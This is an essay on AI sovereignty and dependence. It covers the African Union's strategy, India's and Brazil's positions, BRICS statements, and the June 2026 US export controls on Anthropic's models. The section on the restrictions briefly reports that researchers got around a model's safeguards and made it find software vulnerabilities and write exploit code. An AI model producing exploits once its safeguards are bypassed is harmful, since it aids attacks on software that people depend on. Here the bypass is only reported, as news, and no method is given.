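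Dependency theorists such as the Egyptian economist Samir Amin argued in the 1960s and 1970s that poor countries could grow and still become more reliant on rich ones. AI could easily have the same effect. A programme that gave every African school a free subscription to an American model would narrow the AI divide but make the continent more vulnerable. The strategy's concerns about unequal access and sovereignty can therefore call for conflicting policies, and it does not discuss what to do in that case.

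*Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*, from the research institute ISS Africa, defines AI sovereignty as the ability to develop, host, regulate and use AI "with meaningful autonomy", without relying too much on outside infrastructure, cloud providers and datasets. ISS Africa says Africa already depends on American, Chinese and European companies and on data centres in the Middle East, and that the owners of this infrastructure could use their control for political ends.

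### Who should pay

The strategy devotes about a page to its remedy for dependence. It says AI in Africa should "primarily rely on and depend on investment by African governments" and African companies to secure "sovereign AI capabilities", but acknowledges that African companies currently invest very little.

A few pages later they ask for foreign money. They want help from development agencies and global companies, a regional AI fund that includes international and philanthropic money, and two forums on financing AI in Africa by 2030. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because "primarily" allows for some foreign funding. But African money is unlikely to be the main source any time soon. ISS Africa estimates that the continent's infrastructure needs $130–170 billion a year and gets about $80 billion.

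Who can stop a service afterwards probably matters more than who pays for it. A European agency that pays for a power line in Zambia can't easily take it back, but a ten-year contract with an American cloud company leaves Zambia more vulnerable than before, even if a Zambian pension fund provides all the money. The strategy would do better to judge investments by what happens when the foreign partner leaves.

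### Why the Union rarely mentions Washington or Beijing

The African Union, citing European research from 2021, names the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom and India as the powers that dominate AI development, without singling out the first two. It objects to the gap between Africa and all five, so that objection would still apply if Europe and India caught up and ended the US–China duopoly.

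*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a University of Cambridge study of 99 African Union documents and statements from 2017 to 2024, found only scattered references to China or the West, including a mention of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and occasional comparisons with European and American approaches. Turobov considers this "consistent with" a policy of dealing with several powers and keeping "diplomatic room to manoeuvre". Such a policy would make sense, since China helps to finance Africa's networks, American companies supply much of its software, and offending either side could harm African economies.

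"Consistent with" is a modest claim, and the Union may just care more about capacity. Most of the 99 documents are general digital policies or communiqués, where great-power rivalry might never come up. The Union also has more urgent problems to write about, including the roughly 590 million Africans it counts as living without electricity. Only one of the strategy's fifteen action areas is about Africa's part in global AI governance, and most of the others are about using AI or building the means to use it.

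Capacity doesn't explain everything, though. The strategy names the United States and China when it gives figures for investment or research, but it attributes harm to "advanced countries" or "a handful of companies". Turobov also found that the Union's documents consistently reject imported ethics, so the Union does object to foreign influence without saying whose. This looks like tact, but it needn't be a deliberate strategy, because 55 governments with different foreign partners would struggle to agree on a text that blamed any of those partners. Earlier drafts that named a country would be better evidence of tact, if anyone published them.

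### Blunter statements

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, has gone further than the strategy. In its *Communiqué* (2026), which ministers adopted on 16 April, the Council said Africa needs to "shape and control its AI technology" and ensure its sovereignty "in the entire AI ecosystem". It warned of "digital exploitation" and called for industrial policies that support local data storage, technology transfer and source code disclosure. Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired the meeting, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026).

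Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, describe this as a change of outlook. At its first meeting on AI, in June 2024, the council had mostly been enthusiastic about what AI could do for peace and development. By 2026 the ministers clearly cared about control as well as capacity, but they still named no foreign country. That makes tact a more likely explanation for at least part of the Union's silence.

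The demand for source code suits a police database better than an AI model. A government could use the database's code to check and repair it, but a model's code is of little use without the trained parameters, which the leading American labs do not release. A company could also refuse to sell to a small country that insisted on disclosure. The demand would be harder to refuse if many African governments put it in their contracts together.

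Africans have also been more direct about language than the strategy is. In *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), the transcript of an Internet Governance Forum session, a speaker warned of cultural bias if AI systems learn African languages but are "not trained by us", and added that Africans "can no longer be passively optimistic".

African heads of state met in Nairobi in May 2026. Ndege (2026), in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*, reports that their governments have also shifted from discussing ethics, digital skills and start-ups to discussing cloud services, sovereign data and regional computing capacity. They are asking for more than a better service, but much of what they want is still meant to help them catch up. Even the council's ministers wanted source code "to ensure digital catchup".

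### The end of phase one

The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for writing national strategies, setting up institutions and raising money. The Union plans a review in 2027 and will start the main projects in 2028, so there are few results to judge as the first phase ends.

National strategies have made the most progress. Six countries had their own in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) counted at least fifteen by October 2025, but found that governments were carrying them out unevenly. In 2026 AlgeriaTech reported that half of the Union's members had neither adopted a strategy nor published a draft. Others are still working on theirs, including Gabon, which was finalising its strategy on 30 November 2026 (Whitehead, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026). The OECD's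 *AI governance in Africa* lists poor infrastructure and weak institutions among the obstacles to putting strategies into practice.

The Africa AI Council has taken longer to form. A summit in Kigali endorsed the idea in April 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies that works alongside the Union, formally set up the council that November, according to 35Nord's press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Two months later, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported that the council's structure and authority were still unclear.

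TechAfrica News (2026) reports that the council held its first in-person meeting at a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona. One of the complaints in the strategy is that meetings are held in rich countries' cities. The summit in Guinea where the council was announced also produced partnerships with Microsoft, Google, Visa and Orange, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025).

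Funding has made less progress. TechArena (2025) reports that the Kigali summit's declaration, signed by 54 parties, including the African Union, and supported by the Gates Foundation, announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* (Khoza, 2025) describes a mix of public, private and philanthropic capital. A year later, the Peace and Security Council was still asking the Union's Commission to speed up the creation of an African AI fund. By ISS Africa's figures, the full $60 billion would cover about one year's shortfall in African infrastructure investment.

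The most concrete public offer since then has substantial foreign backing. eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) describes a plan by the bank and the UN Development Programme to raise up to $10 billion by 2035. They announced it at a forum in Nairobi that Kenya organised with Italy. Participants there discussed Africa's "technological sovereignty", according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026).

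### African data centres with American chips

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is a useful test of whether local ownership reduces dependence when the chips are foreign. It runs what it calls an AI factory in Cape Town, a data centre of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The site has more than 2,000 of them, according to *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026). In 2025 Masiyiwa discussed plans for 12,000 Nvidia GPUs at five African sites, and the company now hopes to have 40,000 by 2030.

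If each new GPU did the work of two H100s, all 40,000 together would only about match Huawei's present site at Horinger, which is itself far smaller than the largest American ones. But there is demand for the computing power. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Cape Town site is full. Cassava is in talks to raise as much as $1 billion, mostly for Nvidia chips, from investors in the United States and the Middle East.

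How much a government gains by using such a site depends on what goes wrong. Suppose one South African ministry rents computing power from an American company with servers abroad, and another rents it from Cassava in Cape Town:

| Event | American cloud | Cassava |
|---|---|---|
| The American cloud company closes the ministry's account | Service stops at once | No effect |
| Washington bans chip sales to South Africa | No direct effect | Service continues but cannot grow |
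| Washington bars foreigners from closed frontier models | The ministry loses those models | The ministry loses those models |
| The power fails in Cape Town | The servers keep running | Service depends on backup power |

Cassava therefore protects its customers from a sudden cut-off by a cloud company and gives them a supplier they can sue in a South African court. But they become more exposed to a ban on chips. Such a ban would take effect slowly, because Cassava could keep using the chips it had, perhaps for several years. That would give a government time to respond, provided that another supplier exists.

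Africa currently has hardly any supplier of AI chips other than Nvidia, an American company. *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a service for Egyptian government bodies and businesses that uses Nvidia hardware. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that two planned Moroccan projects, one of them a 500-megawatt site near Casablanca, are also tied to Nvidia. A smaller South African cloud uses over 400 Nvidia GPUs, according to *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026). African customers may soon have a choice of data centres, but nearly all of them will need Nvidia's chips. Huawei makes an alternative, though in far smaller numbers.

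Washington has already shown that it might restrict chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Some of the models come from Nvidia too. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* that it was hosting Nvidia's Nemotron models locally. These models add less to the dependence than the chips do, because they are open-weight and Cassava could keep running the versions it has or replace them with Alibaba's Qwen.

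### Would the Union object from the inside?

The African Union opposes the Security Council veto in principle but wants African permanent members to have it as long as it exists. Its position on AI is similar, though less explicit. It hopes to make the continent "a key player in the global AI landscape", and the Kigali declaration aims to make Africa a global leader. Neither phrase shows that African governments want others to depend on them. A key player might only want antipower, meaning enough AI of its own to be safe from outside pressure.

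The African Union joined the G20, a group of large economies, in 2023, and its AI strategy recommends using the seat to form AI partnerships and narrow Africa's technological gap. This is sensible, but most countries in Asia and Latin America don't have a seat. The Union asks for more inclusive global governance but also plans to work through an exclusive group, so it seems to object mainly to Africa's exclusion and only partly to exclusive groups themselves.

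Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, discusses the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory that the United States, China and the EU are three "digital empires" whose choices about technology spread to other countries. Spiniello asks how the African Union can have influence while others control the infrastructure and the agenda, and sees the strategy as an example of how African states can agree on positions before negotiations begin. This influence comes from persuasion and the number of states acting together, and it wouldn't let the African Union cut off technology that hospitals in other countries depend on.

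Sharing computing power within Africa could still leave smaller states dependent on larger ones. South Africa and North Africa have 65% of the continent's power generation but less than 20% of its people, according to ISS Africa, and Cassava's first computing sites are in Cape Town and Egypt. If Chad's ministries came to run on servers in Cape Town, they would depend on a South African company and on the South African government, which Chadians don't elect. The African Union's AI strategy encourages countries to share computing platforms, but it doesn't give smaller states a right to use them. The Peace and Security Council prefers that data be stored locally, but that wouldn't help Chad much unless it had somewhere to store its data.

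South Africa, Egypt and Morocco could pass the test by guaranteeing their neighbours access and offering them the technology transfer that the council demands from outsiders.

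## India and Brazil: sharing AI more widely or joining the leaders

India has been more explicit than the African Union about the place it wants. In February 2026 its prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that AI "must not be a monopoly, but a multiplier". In an interview the same week, he said India should be "among the top three AI superpowers globally". Those aims are compatible if India shares what it builds, but a country that reached the top three would also have reasons not to share. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has attacked concentrated control of AI more harshly, and Brazil has much less chance of leading.

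### What India means by "democratising" AI

Modi made the remark about monopoly when he opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit held in the Global South. *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (PMINDIA, 2026), the official account of his speech, reports that he called for open code and shared development, and contrasted India with unnamed countries and companies that develop AI in secret as a strategic asset. That description fits OpenAI better than Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its models.

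He also said that AI must be democratised. In Indian policy, this mostly means giving people cheap access to AI rather than a say over it. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, defines democratisation as making compute, datasets and models available and affordable to a wide set of users. It says small firms and universities should be able to use the infrastructure "without needing to own it". The paper is not formal policy, but most of the programmes it describes are the government's own.

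The compute programme gives Indian researchers, start-ups and public bodies access to over 38,000 GPUs, plus 1,050 of Google's specialised AI chips, for under 100 rupees an hour. Jain puts the usual world price at more than 200 rupees. A start-up that rented 1,000 GPUs for 30 days would pay at most

1,000 × 24 × 30 × 100 = 72 million rupees,

or about $800,000, and would save at least as much again. In a speech on narendramodi.in's *AI Impact Summit will shape a human‑centric, sensitive global ecosystem*, Modi promised another 24,000 GPUs within six months. He also said India had shared more than 7,500 datasets and 270 models as national resources. Some of this sharing is conditional, since organisations that contribute data to the national platform can decide who uses it.

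The government is also backing eight start-ups to build "sovereign" Indian models. It covers up to a quarter of their computing costs, 40% of that as grants and 60% in exchange for shares.

All this addresses unequal access within India. A researcher in Patna can now use chips that previously only a large company in Bengaluru could afford, but officials in Delhi decide who qualifies. That is still better than depending on a foreign cloud company, because Indians can vote their government out. The government is also keeping some AI for itself. Jain describes a secure cluster of 3,000 next-generation GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications", which sounds very similar to the strategic asset Modi criticised other countries for having.

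### The New Delhi declaration

When the summit's declaration came out, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes both the United States and China, as well as Brazil, Russia and all 27 EU members, but not South Africa or Pakistan. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the declaration, a low number for a summit centred on the Global South.

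Endorsing it committed the governments to very little, and none of them has to supply chips, money or models. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. The governments "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which covers access to compute and other basic resources. In diplomacy, that phrase acknowledges a document without approving it. They also take note of a collection of AI uses that other countries could copy, and of a network of scientific institutions.

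The New Delhi declaration does not mention concentrated control, dependence on suppliers or what happens when a supplier withdraws. The declaration from the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025, included a phrase about avoiding market concentration. China and India signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, though both later signed in New Delhi. The Americans had other complaints about the Paris text, so the omission of that phrase may not be why they signed. Still, India got more signatories with a text that placed fewer demands on the leading powers.

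There is still a good argument for concentrating on access. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomed the declaration's emphasis on diffusion and openness, because the long-term economic gains from a general-purpose technology come from its spread through the economy. If so, India could do well out of AI without building the best model. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) traces how the summit series moved towards this emphasis, from the catastrophic risks of frontier models in 2023 to adoption and development by the time it reached India.

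Others were less impressed by the summit. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, describes in *AI Impact Summit* (2026) hundreds of signs across New Delhi with the summit's motto, "Welfare for all, happiness of all", beside Modi's photograph. The group's delegates left wondering what welfare and happiness meant there. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) notes both the summit's promise that middle powers could reshape the AI order and its 600,000 recorded participants. Even such a large turnout does not affect who controls the chips.

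### Strategic autonomy

India bases its foreign policy on strategic autonomy, working with rival powers without binding itself to any of them. This approach grew out of non-alignment, India's refusal to join either side in the Cold War. India belongs to both the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

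The policy works quite well for AI models. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers. Yet in January 2025 its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, out of DeepSeek's reach. Three Indian companies also launched their own models during the summit. Indian models don't yet lead even on questions about India, where Google's Gemma 4 beat Sarvam 30B.

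It works much less well for hardware. Nearly all the chips India can buy in quantity for advanced AI are American designs. Huawei makes too few to be a serious alternative, and India, which kept the company out of its 5G trials in 2021, would probably hesitate to rely on it for AI. The government has approved ten chip-making projects with a budget of 760 billion rupees, but Jain reports that the first Indian-made chips are to have features of 28 to 90 nanometres. Leading factories reached 28 nanometres around 2011.

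India has meanwhile moved closer to the United States. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam, and two months later Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion to India. The summit brought more pledges. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost, and NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* quotes Vaishnaw's figure of over $250 billion for infrastructure alone. Many of these pledges are spread over years, and some of the largest came from Indian conglomerates.

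During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to finished chips, largely by relying less on China. The United States had left India out when it launched the group in December 2025. The group's declaration isn't binding, and India went on to host the BRICS leaders seven months later, so India is formally as unaligned as before. But joining has not given India special protection, since Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered Indian users along with everyone else.

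India could still reply that the alternative was worse. It had no other source of chips on this scale, and American money will fund data centres in India, where Indian law applies. The deal is reasonable for a country that wants to catch up, but it is harder to describe as autonomy, because the United States could do without Indian customers far more easily than India could do without American chips.

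### How far India is from third place

In PMINDIA's interview transcript, *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*, Modi pointed out that a Stanford index of countries' AI activity already ranked India third in 2025. The index combines measures such as research, talent and investment. But Jain cites an estimate that India has less than 5% of the world's AI-optimised computing power. Jain also puts India's share of data centre capacity at just 3%, although the country holds almost a fifth of all data. India expects its capacity to grow almost tenfold by 2030, from 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts.

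Even if every GPU matched an H100, India's national pool of 38,000 would have about 3% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Adding the 24,000 GPUs that Modi promised would raise that to about 5%.

That is less hopeless than it sounds. American laws on frontier models commonly set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training. An H100 in a well-run training job performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the pool would need

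10²⁶ / (38,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.6 million seconds,

or about 76 days. On paper, then, India could train a very large model in under three months.

In practice, the chips are spread across several companies' data centres, while a large training run needs them in one place with fast links between them. The pool also exists to serve many small users, all of whom would have to stop work for those 76 days. So the more widely the Indian government shares its chips, the fewer it has for a model that could rival the leaders. At present it allocates more of them to sharing, which is some evidence that it is sincere about access, at least for Indians.

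### Lula's objection

Lula was blunter in New Delhi, and few heads of government have objected so directly to the US–China duopoly. When a few people control algorithms and digital infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* reports that he presented Brazil's new agreements with India as a chance to avoid a return to a "Cold War between two powers", meaning the United States and China.

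Lula also accused a handful of conglomerates of taking Brazilians' data without returning equivalent value, a complaint about how value is shared. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* reports that he had told a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that AI must not become "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires. His targets shift between two countries, a few companies and the very rich. Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* (2026) describes him as worried about countries and corporations together.

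His remedy is the United Nations. According to ANBA, a Brazilian news agency, he told the summit that no other forum could replace the UN's universality in governing AI. A universal forum at least gives every country a formal part in the decisions, which cheap access to AI doesn't. But Brazil still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither the UN nor concentrated power.

At home, Brazil's plans are mostly practical. News On AIR's *Brazil Advocates Human-Centric AI to Strengthen Social Cohesion and Democracy* (2026) reports that Lula described the national AI plan as a way to improve public services and create jobs. The government budgeted 23 billion reais for the plan over 2024–2028, or about $4 billion when Lula received it. That is well below the estimated cost of a single Huawei data centre, at Horinger. About 60% of the money is for business innovation and a quarter is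 for infrastructure and AI development, including a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five most powerful. The plan also supports models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese.

Like India, Brazil wants foreign data centres. In September 2025 Lula's government offered them tax breaks, on condition that they reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market. The condition is a small attempt to secure some local benefit, since a data centre that serves only foreign customers would use Brazilian electricity and do little for Brazilian users such as hospitals. TikTok has since announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará, so Brazil is taking Chinese investment as well as American technology.

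Brazil has also shown that a country can defy a leading power, but that doing so is expensive. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, objecting to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and to Brazilian courts' orders against American social media companies. The courts convicted Bolsonaro that September anyway. Smaller economies might not have held out, which is one reason Lula's preference for acting through the UN makes sense even for a country as large as Brazil.

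### BRICS and the problem of China

Trump's announcement came three days after BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio. The group began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, added South Africa in 2010, and has since added Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders want the UN at the core of AI governance, open-source development and fairer access to AI. They also support each country's right to write its own rules and develop "technological autonomy". *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) presents the call for open source as the main news.

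Near the end, the leaders warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They wrote that AGI could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". They treated dependence as a challenge to sustainable development but did not call it wrong in itself.

The leaders didn't name the few actors. Lula could take them to include Chinese companies, while Xi Jinping's government could take the phrase to mean Silicon Valley. Because China had to agree to every word, BRICS can oppose American dominance much more easily than it can oppose a US–China duopoly.

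Some of the wording especially suits China. The leaders asked for easier access to "critical components" and fewer barriers in AI supply chains, and the best-known barriers are American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese companies are also the leading publishers of open-weight models, so more use of open models would mean more use of theirs. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) describes the statement as closely resembling Beijing's own proposals, and Chinese state media called it a landmark. Sun (2025), in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, illustrated the news with a China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai.

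Brazil and India had their own reasons for wanting open models and a larger role for developing countries, so the guidelines aren't a Chinese document. By signing, China accepted that every country may seek technological autonomy. Brazil could cite this to Beijing if a Chinese supplier tried to lock it in, but couldn't enforce it, because the guidelines aren't binding. They also exclude military AI, where few members would want limits on themselves.

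India took over the BRICS chair in 2026, and members found it harder to agree. Their foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May but were divided over the war in Iran, so they produced a *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) instead of a joint statement. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that the ministers spoke of AI's opportunities for growth and of cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. The summit in February had made similar points.

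The leaders did agree on a joint declaration on 12 September. It recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development, according to People's Daily's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). It also asked for greater representation of developing countries in global decisions generally, according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). The members' science academies were franker about AI. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), from a forum under India's chairmanship, they complained that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". Scientists can write that more easily than a group of governments that includes China, which is one of those countries and takes the chair in 2027.

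### Does India want a third seat?

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes India as hoping to be a counterweight to the United States and China. Critics can fairly ask whether India objects to a few countries leading in AI or only to not being one of them. Modi's statements support both readings. He said in an interview that AI's benefits should not be "hoarded by early adopters", and also that Indian models "will be deployed worldwide" and would serve billions of people.

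India has faced a similar choice before, and Modi has compared AI with nuclear power. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, the year India tested its own weapons for the second time. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports and was founded in response to India's first test. India still calls for worldwide disarmament, but in the meantime it has acquired as many of the nuclear powers' privileges as it could.

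That record suggests India would accept a leading place in AI. It fails the insider test only if it would also accept other countries depending on it as it now depends on the United States. Its open-source promises suggest it wouldn't, but its ambition to supply the world leaves the question open. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* reports that officials at the IndiaAI Mission described a more generous aim, arguing that developing nations should go from "AI takers" to "AI makers". Achieving that would take more than India becoming a third AI superpower.

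India's defenders reasonably reply that Modi's motives hardly matter. A third independent centre would make AI less concentrated, just as a third shop lowers prices in a town with two, even if its owner only wants profit.

The Herfindahl index gives a way to check. Suppose the 18% of compute outside the United States and China belongs to six countries with 3% each, and India, one of the six, grows to 10%. The result depends on who loses the seven points:

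| | United States | China | India | Five others together | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 72% | 10% | 3% | 15% | 5,338 |
| India gains from the United States | 65% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 4,470 |
| India gains from the five others | 72% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 5,397 |

In the first case, concentration falls a good deal. In the second, it rises slightly because India has outbid smaller countries for scarce chips. Real growth would probably mix the two. If the world's total keeps rising, other countries can lose share and still have more chips than before.

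Whether the centre is independent matters more. Google's hub in Visakhapatnam will raise India's share by location but not by ownership. A third centre built on Google's servers and Nvidia's chips would do little for anyone worried about Washington. The reply therefore depends on India having its own models and some hardware that nobody else can withhold, and India is much closer to having the models than the hardware.

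Brazil does better on the test, partly because it has less to give up. Lula asked for universal rules instead of a place among the top three, which Brazil has little prospect of getting anyway. But Brazil does campaign alongside India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, the one institution where it has a chance of joining the top group. Nobody knows whether Brazil would still want the UN General Assembly to have a say over AI if it had a frontier lab of its own.

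### Smaller neighbours

Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They could gain a lot from Indian AI, starting with language. People on both sides of India's borders speak Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, so a model that works well in Kolkata should work fairly well in Dhaka. American companies have less reason than Indian ones to build such a model.

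They also have reasons to be careful. Modi told the summit that cooperation during the Covid pandemic had made the impossible possible, and India did send vaccines to many countries early in 2021. But that March it stopped exporting them as its own cases rose. Bangladesh had received 7 million of the 30 million doses it had ordered from an Indian manufacturer when deliveries stopped. Most governments would also have put their own citizens first, so any country that depends on another's supply runs this risk.

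Nepal fared worse in 2015, when fuel lorries from India stopped crossing the border for months after Nepal adopted a constitution that India disliked. Nepal accused India of a blockade, but India denied it and blamed protesters on the Nepali side. Either way, Nepalis cooked on firewood because nearly all their fuel came through one neighbour. Nepal's hospitals would be in much the same position if they came to depend on AI models running on Indian servers. They would be far less exposed if they could download Indian models and keep them.

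Paraguay has grievances of its own against Brazil. The two countries each own half of the Itaipu dam, one of the largest power stations in the world, but under their 1973 treaty Paraguay could sell its unused electricity only to Brazil, for far less than the market price. In 2009 Lula agreed to triple the compensation Brazil paid for this electricity. In 2025 his government acknowledged that Brazil's intelligence agency had spied on Paraguayan officials to learn their position in talks over the dam. It said the operation began under Bolsonaro and that Lula's administration ended it in 2023.

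## Middle powers and access that can be withdrawn

Even countries much richer than Nepal can suddenly lose a foreign supply. On a Friday evening in June 2026, users in Canada, France and Japan lost access to the most capable AI models on the market because the US government had told an American company not to serve foreigners.

These three countries have few of the grievances that African governments raise. They belong to all seven of the governance initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted in 2024, they can afford to buy AI, and the leading models work well in their languages. But they could still lose access to AI, so they object mainly to needing another government's permission to use it.

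### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponised interdependence" for a state's use of a hub in an economic network to watch other countries or cut them off.

Hubs form because they save money. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, connects more than 11,000 institutions. If every pair of them needed a separate link, they would need

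11,000 × 10,999 / 2 ≈ 60 million links.

Through SWIFT, each institution needs only one. The saving is also what makes the hub so hard to leave.

Farrell and Newman call spying through a hub the panopticon effect, and excluding someone from it the chokepoint effect. States have used SWIFT for both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and an EU regulation. A state needs legal authority over the hub, and officials able to use it, to produce either effect.

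Frontier models on American servers are hubs too, though for a different reason. Training one costs so much that few companies try, while serving another customer costs little. The chokepoint effect, losing access, is the obvious risk, but the panopticon effect, being watched, also matters to governments. A ministry that drafts its negotiating position with an American model sends the draft to a company that must obey American law. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent. A ministry can avoid both problems by running a downloaded model on its own servers.

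### The June 2026 restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. In early June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the *Financial Times*: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and eight European countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was also about to join.

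On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

The US Commerce Department issued its order three days later, on 12 June. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States, citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone, Americans included. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models instead of chips.

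The US government cited national security for the order but at first gave Anthropic no specific details, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code to exploit one of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible".

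Allies responded within four days. On 14 June the European Commission said that controls "should not be discriminatory" against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026), and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on too few models. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked Washington for an explanation (ABC Color, *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA*, 2026). By the end of June, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing were offering models as alternatives to the banned ones (Constantin, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, 2026).

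On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) called "certain trusted partners". The same day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government barred a public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limited release, and adds that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Either way, a customer in Toronto outside that group could not use the model.

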